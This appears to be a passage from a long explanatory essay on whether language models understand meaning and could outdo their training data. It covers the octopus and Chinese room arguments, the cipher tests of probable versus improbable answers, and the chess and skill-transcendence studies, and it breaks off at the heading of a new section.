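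By their model, swimming straight takes 19.2 seconds at 14 metres and the beach route takes 15.3, so these mistakes lost Elvis several seconds in the water. He was nearly perfect on the shore, but precision hardly matters there. The model may overstate the loss, because it allows no time for getting in and out of the water. A reader commenting on *Optimal Fetching* suggested that Elvis may simply like swimming.

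The table compares three possible explanations, including a fixed habit of turning at about one-seventh of the ball's distance from the shore.

| Situation | Planning the quickest route | Maximising closing speed | Fixed habit | Elvis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start on the shore, 2003 speeds | y = 0.144x | y = 0.144x | y = 0.144x | 0.167x on average |
| Start on the shore, 2007 chasing speeds | y = 0.249x | y = 0.249x | y = 0.144x | No data |
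| Start 4 m out, ball 11 to 14 m along | Use the beach | Swim straight | No prediction | Swam straight |
| Start 4 m out, ball more than 15 m along | Use the beach | Swim straight | No prediction | Used the beach |

None of the three explanations fits everything Elvis did. He may have judged closing speeds on the beach and learned separately, from many afternoons at the lake, that going ashore is worth it for a long throw. Nine trials with one dog can't confirm that, but they are evidence against both exact planning and the moment-to-moment rule as a complete account.

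### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase *competence without comprehension* for abilities that work well although their owner doesn't understand why. In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), he says that such abilities are everywhere in nature, and that comprehension is almost always optional and, where it appears, partial and variable, even in people. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (2009), he finds the same idea in Darwin and Turing. Natural selection can produce a well-designed animal without knowing how to make one, and a machine can calculate perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

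One of Dennett's examples is a rat that avoids a food after a single bad experience with it. The rat relies on the smell, so it is easy to trick, even though it looks as if it has thought about what caused the illness. Dennett describes this reliance as a simple substitute for a more comprehending model. Comparing closing speeds would likewise be a simple substitute for working out the quickest route, and you could trick a dog that depends on it by starting the dog in the water.

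However, Elvis is competent at fetching, not at calculus. He may well understand something about fetching, such as that running is faster than swimming. His case shows that an animal can act in line with a theory without knowing the theory, but it doesn't show that he understands nothing.

Dennett goes further in his 2017 book, which Clatterbuck quotes, and says we should not attribute comprehension if we can explain a competence without it. Clatterbuck objects that this rule depends on strong assumptions about what kinds of minds exist and how they evolved. Dennett allows that some animals try out actions in an internal model before they act, but says they need not comprehend the model. An animal that hasn't acted yet can't have learned from the results which option is best, so Clatterbuck asks what selects among the options if nothing inside the animal understands them.

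This would apply to Elvis if he really chose between the beach and the water in advance. Dennett replies that each option may trigger an immediate feeling of attraction or aversion, and that these feelings rank the options. He offers this as a sketch, not a tested theory, but it does show that choosing in advance needn't involve much understanding. Still, an animal that compares several possible futures and picks a good one already has part of what we usually mean by understanding a situation, so the rule applies less clearly here than it does to the rat.

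In *Competence without Comprehension*, a review of Dennett's book, the philosopher David Papineau objects that most social scientists think advanced human culture depends crucially on people understanding which means will achieve which ends. According to Philosophy Talk, he also complains that Dennett doesn't distinguish enough between human and animal comprehension. That complaint has some force here, because people eventually wrote down a general theory of quickest paths and dogs didn't. Competence without comprehension can explain how Elvis fetches a ball, but whether it could ever lead to calculus remains an open question.

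### Changing the problem

On an ordinary throw, Elvis and a mathematician choose nearly the same entry point. To distinguish their abilities, we have to change the problem and see whether each ability carries over.

Changing the terrain or the starting point would test how far Elvis's skill at fetching extends. Pennings suggested replacing the beach and the lake with cleared pavement and deep snow. The mathematician Leonid Dickey asked what a dog would do if it started some way back from the water, or if the ground changed gradually, but he had no data, according to Science News. A dog that could handle all of these changes would have a very flexible skill but still might not know any calculus.

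Other variations use the same mathematics without a ball. Pennings mentions finding the longest board that people can carry around a corner between two corridors. Someone who knows calculus follows the same steps as for the beach, writing the length as a function of an angle and finding where its derivative is zero. For corridors 1 metre wide, the answer is about 2.83 metres. Elvis's skill doesn't help with the board, because it depends on seeing a ball and moving towards it.

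A language model can write out calculus, whereas Elvis only runs a path that calculus describes. But a rule for producing correct lines of calculus can also substitute for understanding it. The power rule ("bring the exponent down and subtract one") works for any power of x, including those that no textbook prints. Applied to 7ˣ, it gives x · 7ˣ⁻¹, which is wrong. The correct answer is 7ˣ multiplied by the natural logarithm of 7, but someone who understands a derivative as a slope can see the problem without knowing that. At x = 0 the rule gives a slope of zero, but the curve is clearly rising there.

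Even this change is too small to test a language model, because every calculus textbook covers 7ˣ and the model could have learned a second rule for it. A better test uses a case that is absent from the training text and for which the simpler rules and the theory give different answers. Researchers have tested small models in this way and found that they can predict orbits without having learned the law of gravity. A tester also has to rule out other reasons for failure. Elvis might have switched to the beach late because he judged poorly, or because he spent a few seconds scrambling through the shallows, which the formula ignored. Timing him in and out of the water would help to decide which.

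## The octopus that learns language from text alone

A dog surrounded by calculus books never learns to predict them, so it can't show us what a very good predictor would still lack. The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagined a learner that predicts language extremely well, and argued that it still wouldn't know what any of it meant. (NLU is short for natural language understanding.)

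### The islanders and the octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands. They find telegraphs that earlier visitors left behind and start chatting through an underwater cable. O, a highly intelligent octopus who has never seen either island, taps the cable and listens. He knows no English, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict accurately how B will reply to A. One day he feels lonely, so he cuts the cable and answers A himself, pretending to be B.

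O manages small talk with little trouble, because it only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions and asks how B got on with it. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A talked about similar things, so O says that. A may well be satisfied with the reply, but only because she thinks it comes from a person who knows what a catapult is. Finally, an angry bear chases A, and she grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O doesn't understand her, so he can't help.

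They call any observable piece of language *form*, whether it is ink, sound or bytes in a file. *Meaning* is the relation between a form and what the speaker wants to get across by using it, and understanding is working out the second from the first. When someone says "Open the window!", what they want concerns an actual window. The argument then goes like this:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to something outside language.
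2. A learner can't work out that relation from expressions alone.
3. Text gives a language model nothing but expressions.
4. So a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

Bender and Koller also predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They think O would need to memorise infinitely many replies, because people constantly talk about new things. Block's lookup table has this problem, but O wouldn't if he had found general rules for producing sensible replies.

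### Java code and the GPT-2 tests

Bender and Koller's second example is a hypothetical model trained on all the correct code in the programming language Java on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. The model sees only the code, never what a program outputs for a given input. A tester then asks it to run a program. Bender and Koller take the meaning of a program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, so the model would have to know something its training never covered. They agree that the test is "patently unfair" and say that this is their point.

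Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes *unit tests*, short pieces of code that check other code. For example, a test might check that `add(3, 5)` equals 8. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from these tests, but only if its developers equip it to recognise and interpret them. A model trained to predict the next token doesn't seem to need that help. It has to predict the 8 like any other token, and it will do so better if it has learned what `add` does, even if nobody tells it that the line is a test. Bender and Koller's conclusion may hold for a collection without any such examples, but the code on GitHub includes them.

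In December 2019, Bender and Koller also tested GPT-2, then one of the best-known language models. They asked it to continue a story in which a man with nothing but sticks is running from a bear and asks a survivalist for advice. In one continuation, the survivalist told the man to punch the bear and run to the store. In another, he told the man to strap the sticks to his own chest. They then had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number at all. They concluded that GPT-2 could not do this sum, and argued that no pure language model could.

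The claim about all language models was wrong. Current products add three and five easily, but developers train them on more than text, so research on prompts is better evidence. Antikythera's *Transformers* describes a 2022 paper in which Google researchers asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the prompt included a similar problem with only its answer. When the example also showed the working, the model wrote out its own working and correctly answered 9. The researchers didn't train the models further, and one of those they tested, PaLM, was a base model. Writing out the steps helps because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it does more computation when it writes a longer answer.

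A current model will also give sensible advice about bears, because it has read what many people have written about them, whereas O had only two islanders' conversations to learn from. The amount of text clearly matters for Bender and Koller's behavioural prediction, despite their claim that it doesn't matter.

### The Chinese room

Bender and Koller's argument has a famous predecessor in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which responded to claims that certain programs understood simple stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, such a program could answer that he didn't, although the story never mentions it.

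Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with piles of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. When people outside pass in Chinese symbols, he uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand back, identifying them only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

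According to the *systems reply*, Searle is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules and his notes, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the symbol for a hamburger refers to hamburgers.

This answer assumes that if Searle doesn't understand, nothing inside him does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes several objections to that assumption. In David Cole's example, people outside the room ask "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be about Searle, so if anyone understands the conversation, it is someone else, and Searle's failure to understand is no evidence that they don't. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve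 the equations for catching a cricket ball without our understanding those equations. These objections show only that Searle hasn't ruled out the possibility that the system understands Chinese.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks used the systems reply against Searle in a 2002 book. After ChatGPT began answering questions in good Chinese, he argued in *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink* that it does not understand, because it has no contact with physical reality. He admits that his two positions conflict.

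Searle assumes perfect answers from the start, so no improvement in a model's answers could refute him, but good answers do count against Bender and Koller, who expect the answers to go wrong. Bender and Koller also accept that a model could learn some meaning if its training data included photographs or other links to the world, whereas Searle's conclusion covers any program.

Neither argument needs to be about consciousness. In 2010 Searle said his conclusion concerned consciousness and *intentionality*, the property of being about something, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his original argument doesn't directly support that description. Someone could hold that a program understands Chinese without being conscious. O is clearly conscious, since he gets lonely, but he still doesn't know what a coconut is, so making a model conscious would not solve the problem that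 Bender and Koller describe.

### Meaning from relations between concepts

One way to resist the octopus argument is to deny that meaning has to be a link to something outside language. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) defends *conceptual role theory*, the view that a word's meaning comes largely from how its concept relates to other concepts.

Piantadosi and Hill's main example is a postage stamp. Stamps could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. You know what "postage stamp" means without having considered all these cases, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the objects themselves can't fix its meaning. The important facts are that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards were introduced, people knew at once that they could buy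 stamps with them. Similarly, f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration, and it means something even to people who can say very little about what force or mass ultimately is.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a word's role. They accept that O is missing some of the role of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like. They conclude that models probably have important parts of meaning but not all of it.

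Millière and Buckner note that the theory traditionally requires sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from what. A model might represent "maximum" and "minimum" as similar because they occur in similar sentences, but if it confused them when drawing conclusions, it would not have the concepts.

Others argue that even a perfect grasp of these relations would not be enough. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even on theories based on inference, meaning requires some interaction with the world, as when someone points and says "This is a cat." This is plausible for "cat", but less so for logical words. On the conceptual role view, the meaning of "and" consists of rules such as that "A and B" implies A. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) maintains that "and" still has no meaning when a model produces it. But if the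 model follows the rules reliably, this can be true only if meaning requires something more than following them, and a conceptual role theorist has no reason to accept that.

Another reply accepts that meaning requires reference but denies that each speaker has to establish it personally. We can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because we belong to a community that has passed his name down. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that models may inherit reference from the same community through its writing. If so, O's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts. This reply answers the claim about meaning, but O still couldn't pick out a coconut, so he would be no better able to help A build the catapult.

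### Traces of the world in text

A learner might also be able to work out what expressions mean even if its data contain only expressions. Piantadosi and Hill point out that people can build a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, because gravity produced those movements. Similarly, people's concepts shape the text they write, so the text contains evidence about those concepts.

They also mention a mathematical result about recovering a complicated process from a very limited record of it. Suppose you watch a wheel turning steadily and write down only the height of one point on its rim. You usually can't tell from a single height whether the point is going up or down. But if you plot each height against the height a quarter of a turn earlier, the points form a circle, so the list of heights contains the shape of the motion even though no single height does. The result shows that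 knowing a learner's data leave a lot out isn't enough to tell what the learner could recover. It doesn't show that a model can recover the world from text, because text is a much messier record than the list of heights.

Piantadosi and Hill also cite some direct evidence. In one study, a model trained on text recovered much of the structure of colour space without seeing any colours. In another, a few examples were enough to match a model's concepts to things in the real world. If this holds generally, an octopus that already knew how people talk about coconuts might need to see only one or two to learn what the word refers to.

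In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Rothschild (2024) argues that text is an unusually good record to learn from, because language describes what people care about and leaves out most other details. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store. A 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million bits, even at low quality, and most of them record details such as the look of the street. He thinks this is why models trained on language can reason about such a wide range of subjects while other AI systems can't. By "reason" he means only producing reasonable conclusions, and he sets aside whether models have the mental states that accompany reasoning in people.

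Rothschild asked GPT-4o what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered that the roll would move towards the lower side and might fall off. That is reasonable if the roll is lying on its side, but a roll standing on its end would probably stay put. Rothschild offers this as an example, not experimental evidence, and notes that GPT-4's abilities probably don't come from next-token prediction alone.

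The efficiency that Rothschild describes has a drawback, because writers leave out whatever they expect their readers to know, including which way up people usually put a roll of toilet paper. Bender and Koller make a related point when they say that A alone gives O's replies their meaning. A model trained on text has to infer what writers didn't mention, and it will sometimes get this wrong in ways that a child wouldn't.

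Bender and Koller said that accurate translation by a model trained on separate texts in two languages, with no paired sentences, would seem to contradict their conclusion. Antikythera explains how this could work. Turkish and English speakers mostly talk about the same things, so the relations between Turkish words resemble those between English ones, and a model can match the two patterns. In 2021 Google's LaMDA, which had not been trained to translate, correctly translated a Turkish sentence about a nurse, except that it assumed the nurse was a woman. This is only one sentence, and LaMDA's training text may have included some translations. But Bender and Koller also said that such a success might just show that translation doesn't require understanding. That answer could be given to any success, as could the sceptics' worry about hidden shortcuts.

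### Calculus and coconuts

Bender and Koller allow that language can be about abstract worlds, and they treat arithmetic as one. But text can't cut a learner off from arithmetic as it cuts O off from coconuts, because you can't put a coconut on a page but you can put a calculation there. For example, to find the slope of x², take the slope between two nearby points on the curve:

((x + h)² − x²)/h = (2xh + h²)/h = 2x + h

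As h shrinks to zero, this approaches 2x. The whole derivation consists of symbols, and a reader can check each step by the rules of algebra. Similarly, anyone who knows the rules of Java can run a Java program with a pencil. So in the Java example, a language model needs more symbols, which its training text could easily contain.

In some branches of mathematics, people can reason correctly without being able to tell from the text what its words refer to. If you take a theorem of plane projective geometry and exchange "point" with "line", and "lies on" with "passes through", you always get another theorem. Someone who knew only these theorems couldn't tell which word stood for the dots and which for the straight marks, but they could prove everything that a geometer can. A sceptic may still say that this person doesn't know what the words mean, but that isn't a reason to expect mistakes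 in their proofs.

The octopus argument therefore gives little reason to think a model couldn't do pure calculus. It doesn't rule out deriving calculus either, because the geometry and algebra that came before calculus can also be written down.

Applying calculus to motion is harder, and the coconut catapult is a good example. If we ignore air resistance and the height of the catapult, a coconut launched at speed v and angle θ lands at a distance of

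R = v² sin(2θ)/g

where g is about 9.8 metres per second squared. The derivative of R with respect to θ is 2v² cos(2θ)/g, which is zero at 45 degrees, so that angle gives the longest shot.

Suppose O had overheard physics lectures instead of small talk. He could tell A to aim the catapult at 45 degrees. If she replied that the coconut had gone 30 metres, he could work out that it left the catapult at about 17 metres per second and predict that it would go about 26 metres at 30 degrees, which A could then test. O would be applying calculus to a new case without ever having seen a coconut.

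However, A has to recognise the coconut, measure the angle and pace out the distance. Textbook word problems leave out this work because somebody has already turned the situation into numbers, as Pennings did with his tape measure on the beach. If the catapult's arm sticks just before release, O's prediction will be wrong, and he can't find out why unless A notices the problem and mentions it.

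## Whether a predictor can outdo the writers it learns from

Many people think that a language model can at best become as capable as the most capable people who wrote its training text. By the same reasoning, the octopus could never know more than the two islanders, since he learned everything he knew about language from them. If this reasoning were right, a model trained on the mathematics of 1650 could never go beyond it.

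### Factoring what somebody else multiplied

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) uses an example to argue that predicting text can be harder than writing it. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. Suppose one line is "2021, 43, 47". Its writer only had to choose 43 and 47 and multiply them, but a model that has read "2021" has to factor it to predict the 43.

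One way to factor 2021 is to try each prime in turn. None of the thirteen primes from 2 to 41 divides it, but 43 does, and the quotient is 47. If the list always puts the smaller prime first, that prime can't be greater than √2021, which is just under 45. A model that used this limit but couldn't factor might spread its probability evenly over the 14 primes below 45, for a loss of about 3.8 bits, while a model that could factor would have almost no loss. If the list had the primes first ("43, 47, 2021"), a model could predict 2021 by multiplying them.

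A model could memorise the factors of all 210 products of two different two-digit primes, but five-digit primes give about 35 million products. With primes of several hundred digits, a computer can still multiply them in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to factor the result. Yudkowsky concedes that GPTs won't manage to factor products of large primes, but his point is that nothing guarantees that a predictor needs only as much intelligence as the writer.

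Predicting the answers in a calculus textbook can be harder than writing them. A teacher who wants an integration exercise can start with x² sin x and differentiate it to get 2x sin x + x² cos x. Students are then given that expression to integrate, and x² sin x is printed at the back of the book. To predict the answer to a new exercise of this kind, a model has to integrate, which is usually much harder than differentiating.

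Some of Yudkowsky's other examples involve facts that the writer looked up or observed. The results section of a scientific paper, for instance, reports experimental results that perhaps nobody could have predicted. He also points out that predicting a person's mistakes is different from being prone to them, just as an actress can play a careless person convincingly without being careless herself.

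Ranard (2026) has turned predictions of this sort into a benchmark. A model sees part of a technical paper and the beginning of an equation, and writes a forecast of how the equation ends. A separate scorer measures how much the forecast raises the probability of the real ending. The task draws on both reasoning and familiarity with how such papers look, as Ranard acknowledges, so we couldn't tell from a good score how much of each a model had used.

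### What the factoring example leaves open

The example does show that the training task leaves room to improve beyond human ability. A model that already predicted text as well as the best human reader could still reduce its loss by learning to factor. The blog post *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same argument.

It doesn't show that training will find the solution. Suppose one token in a billion is the first factor in a list like this. Learning to factor would lower the average loss by about 4 billionths of a bit per token, and predicting commas slightly better would probably lower it far more. The factoring method must also fit into the limited computation a model does for each token.

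A reply posted on the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, discussion sites for AI safety research and effective altruism, accepts that there is no ceiling but disputes several of Yudkowsky's other steps, mainly his claim that GPTs have a harder task than "being an actual human". It points out that brains also learn by predicting what the senses will detect, and that this task has no ceiling either. Perfectly predicting the activity of the light receptors in your eyes would be as hard as perfectly predicting the internet.

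The difficulty of a task tells us little about what a learner with limited resources will do. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, for example, but that doesn't show they are any good at it. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that could listen to someone making up nonsense words and assign a 20% probability to the correct next one. According to the reply, a limited system would be unlikely to learn such predictions, since it could reduce its loss more easily elsewhere. Often the easiest way to predict a person's systematic mistakes would be to copy the process that produces them, which makes prediction close to imitation again.

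Yudkowsky replied that he meant only that being human isn't enough to solve the GPTs' task. That is clearly true, but it doesn't establish whether people or models are more capable. A phone can store a random 50,000-digit number, which a person can't do, but there are many other tasks that only the person can do.

GPT-4 may have learned clever procedures because they help to predict text, or because people wrote down their own procedures and the model learned to follow them. According to the reply, it is probably a mixture of both. Following written procedures could be enough to apply calculus, but to derive it, a model would have to combine steps in a way that no writer had.

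### The training task and the finished system

One reviewer of Yudkowsky's post complained that its title describes what GPTs are, while its argument concerns only their training task. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander uses the same distinction to criticise people who call models "just" next-token predictors.

Alexander argues that a model's internal processing needn't resemble its training task, and he compares models with human brains. Evolution favoured survival and reproduction, and it produced brains that, according to a theory called *predictive coding*, learn largely by predicting what the senses will detect next. Similarly, AI companies want useful products, and they build models that learn by predicting tokens. A child learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus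 three is", but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about what the teacher will say or about reproduction.

He supports this with a case in which the task really is to predict a token. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. To do this well, a model must track how many characters the line already has and whether the next word will fit. As Alexander describes it, Claude represents these quantities as positions along spiral curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves. Claude is therefore doing much more than recording which tokens tend to come before a line break.

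The essay, like Keller and Eisenmann's comparison with evolution, removes one reason for denying that models think, but it doesn't show that they reason well about mathematics. Alexander accepts that models and people may differ in important ways, but attributes any differences to what each had to predict.

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) takes the opposite view, that "reasoning" describes the format of a model's output, not the logic of the system. It illustrates this by describing a language model as a *Markov process*, in which each step depends only on the present state (here, the text so far). But a program that does long division one digit at a time without mistakes also fits that description, so the description doesn't rule out that a system follows logical rules.

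*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) proposes that models make purely statistical inferences, which look like reasoning because people's reasoning has left patterns in the text. A model connects smoke with fire, for example, because writers often mention smoke as an effect of fire. This proposal explains success on familiar subjects well. If it is right, models should struggle when the familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer, so we can test it on problems where the correct answer is unlikely text.

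### Ciphers with unlikely answers

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of this kind. (*Autoregression* means next-token prediction.) The paper also uses an analogy with evolution, but emphasises what a system's history leaves behind. People walk upright with a body plan that evolved for four legs, and many have bad backs as a result. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues predicted that a model would do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the correct answer was a probable piece of text. They expected the probability of the input to have a smaller effect, and all three effects to appear even when a simple rule completely determines the answer.

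The main example is a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, which is often used to hide spoilers online, turns "cat" into "png". Anyone who can undo a shift of 13 should also be able to undo a shift of 2, whether or not the message makes sense.

McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site and made an improbable version of each by replacing some words with unlikely ones and shuffling the result. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences from a shift cipher and 13% of the improbable ones. When given the words in reverse order, it restored 97% of the ordinary sentences and 53% of the improbable ones. With a cipher shift of 2, which is about 60 times rarer online than a shift of 13, it decoded a sentence that should have read "Well, if they don't come, so be it" as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it".

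Arithmetic showed the same pattern. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is how you convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of probable answers with Bayes' rule. The probability of a candidate answer, given the coded message, is proportional to

P(message | answer) × P(answer)

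The first factor is how likely that answer is to produce this message, and the second is how common the answer is as ordinary text. If a model knew the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, so the second wouldn't matter. But GPT-4 once decoded the made-up name "Annathon" as "Annabeth". Suppose, for illustration, that its grasp of the cipher gave the message a probability of 0.9 if the answer was "Annathon" and 0.05 if it was "Annabeth", but that "Annabeth" was 100 times more common. The products would be in the ratio 0.9 to 5, so "Annathon", the correct name, would have only a 15% chance.

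GPT-4 must have had some working method for decoding, because nobody could get even 13% of the scrambled sentences right by guessing. McCoy and colleagues say explicitly that some cases are harder for models, not impossible, and that better prompts raise the scores considerably. People have a similar weakness, as when a proofreader reads the word that ought to be there instead of the one on the page.

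A year later, some of the same researchers tested o1, an OpenAI model trained with rewards to work through problems before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports a large improvement on rare tasks. o1 formed acronyms almost perfectly from the second letters of words, as it did from the first. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable, and it wrote longer reasoning for the improbable ones. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with *i*, o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

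A sample answer from GPT-4o in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) shows the effect within a single message. With a shift of 3, the model decoded "udnler coptzh" as "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but the first should be "rakibo". The model had correctly explained how to undo the shift, but it wrote an English word instead. When decoding certain ciphers in *CipherBank* (2025), all the models made many errors on names, which are often hard to guess from context.

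The tendency persists in newer models. *Rashid* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.1 could decipher and translate enciphered text in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French. The model consistently guessed that the original language was English. Even with extra materials, it relied mostly on the supplied word meanings and examples instead of undoing the cipher. The paper suggests that a model with suitable training or more specific instructions might do better.

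A model would probably struggle to derive calculus from earlier texts. The task would be extremely rare in those texts, and the correct answer would be improbable, since nobody had written it yet. McCoy and colleagues' findings suggest that models are least reliable in such cases. However, o1 decoded almost half of the least probable messages, so a good enough procedure can produce a correct answer even when that answer is improbable.

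### A chess model that beat its teachers

The factoring example concerns what training rewards. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a real model trained only by prediction could do better than everyone who produced its data. They used chess because players have ratings that estimate their strength from their results.

The researchers trained small models, with 50 million weights, on games from a collection of about a billion from the website Lichess. The models learned to predict the written record of each game one character at a time, and had no access to the board, the players' ratings or the rules. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish at each of three levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal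 move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, which makes a model pick its most probable continuation almost every time, the first two models reached ratings of about 1500, though another passage in the paper gives about 1450 for the 1000 model. The 1000 model was therefore at least about 450 points stronger than any player in its training set. The 1500 model didn't exceed the rating limit of its training set. Memorized games can't easily explain the first two models' success, because most positions after about move 15 are unique.

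The temperature was crucial. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if every player is equally likely to have supplied any given example, a perfect imitator sampling at a temperature of 1 can't outperform the best of them. It plays each player's moves as often as that player contributed them, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best player's.

Lowering the temperature works like a vote. Suppose that in some position 40% of players choose the best move and 10% choose each of six others. A model that has learned these figures exactly will play the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1. At 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales, which gives

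0.4² / (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²) = 0.16/0.22 ≈ 73%

The table compares this with a position where the popular move is a mistake and the best move is one of the six that only 10% of players choose.

| Temperature | Chance of the best move if 40% of players choose it | Chance of the best move if 10% choose it and 40% make the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 4.5% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.4% |
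| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The vote therefore helps only if players make different mistakes. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with a single blunder. If other players rarely make the same blunder in that position, a model sampled at a low temperature will avoid it.

Stockfish's analysis of the 1000 model's games fits this explanation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 increased the model's estimated chance of winning, averaged over positions, from 37.8% to about 40%. The gain came mostly from large improvements in a small number of positions. The model chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%, so it was still far from playing perfectly.

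Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because its data were less varied. In common positions, moves varied most in the data from players rated up to 1000 and least in the data from players rated up to 1500. They say, roughly, that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same comparison doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000. Stronger players presumably make fewer careless mistakes and share the misunderstandings that remain. Another possible explanation is that a model of this size can't play better than about 1500 without seeing the board, since the other two models also ended up at about that rating.

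Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, so the effect isn't limited to chess. But Zhang and colleagues warn that they have shown only that low temperatures remove errors. Their experiments provide no evidence that low temperatures lead to new abstract reasoning, or to solutions a human expert couldn't have found. In the example above, 40% of players already knew the best move.

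A majority vote among texts could correct a copying error that appears in one edition of Euclid but not in the others. But a vote in 1650 would have favored whatever most mathematicians already believed, so it would have been useless for finding the general rules of differentiation in texts that didn't contain them.

### Combining what different writers know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can exceed its sources: *skill denoising*, *skill selection* and *skill generalisation*. The vote in the chess experiment is an example of denoising. To study all three, the researchers invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could have learned them from ordinary text. They then simulated experts who each knew some of these facts, and trained language models on what the experts wrote.

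In the denoising experiment, 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to 20%, as expected from Zhang and colleagues' proof.

Selection means relying on whoever knows the subject. A lawyer who is always right about law and always wrong about codes would score 50% on a test split evenly between the two subjects, and so would a cryptographer with the opposite strengths. If the lawyer wrote 90% of the text about law and the cryptographer wrote 90% of the text about codes, a model that imitated this text perfectly would score 90%, even at temperature 1. If each wrote half of the text on each subject, the model would score only 50%.

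Abreu and colleagues prove a general condition for two experts, *a* and *b*. The model can beat both only if, on average over the test questions,

(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b) > 0

Here r is how well an expert answers the question, and g is the probability that a text on that question came from that expert. The condition is that people write more about the things they understand better than others do. In the experiments, models reached almost perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about their own subjects.

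Generalisation is closest to what deriving calculus would require, because no single expert knows the answer. Suppose one expert writes that the capital of Norland is Vesk, and another that the mayor of Vesk is Tam Orrin. Neither expert knows who the mayor of Norland's capital is, but a model trained on both could combine the two facts. Abreu and colleagues argue that once there are enough examples of combined facts, learning one way to combine them is simpler than memorising every combination separately.

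To test this, they trained a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion weights on the individual facts and on 80,000 combinations that a single expert would know. The model learned the individual facts almost perfectly. On combinations that needed two experts, it got 34% right, compared with 20% for a method that always chose the most common answer of the right type. When the experts' paragraphs stated the same facts in more varied words, accuracy rose to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step (first Vesk, then its mayor), it got more than 60% right.

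The last figure is less impressive than it looks. Abreu and colleagues point out that naming the intermediate item turns the problem into skill selection, because each step then requires a fact that some expert knew. A proof can work in much the same way, reaching an unfamiliar conclusion through familiar steps. But here the training examples had already shown the model that it should follow two links, and the question specified which ones, whereas a mathematician looking for a new method has to find out which facts to combine.

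Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't capture *skill discovery*. In their experiments, every relation in a correct answer had already appeared in the training text, so even a perfect score wouldn't have shown that a model could come up with a new one. Several groups have since tried to test discovery more directly, using models whose training text ends before a known breakthrough.

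## What small trained models compute inside

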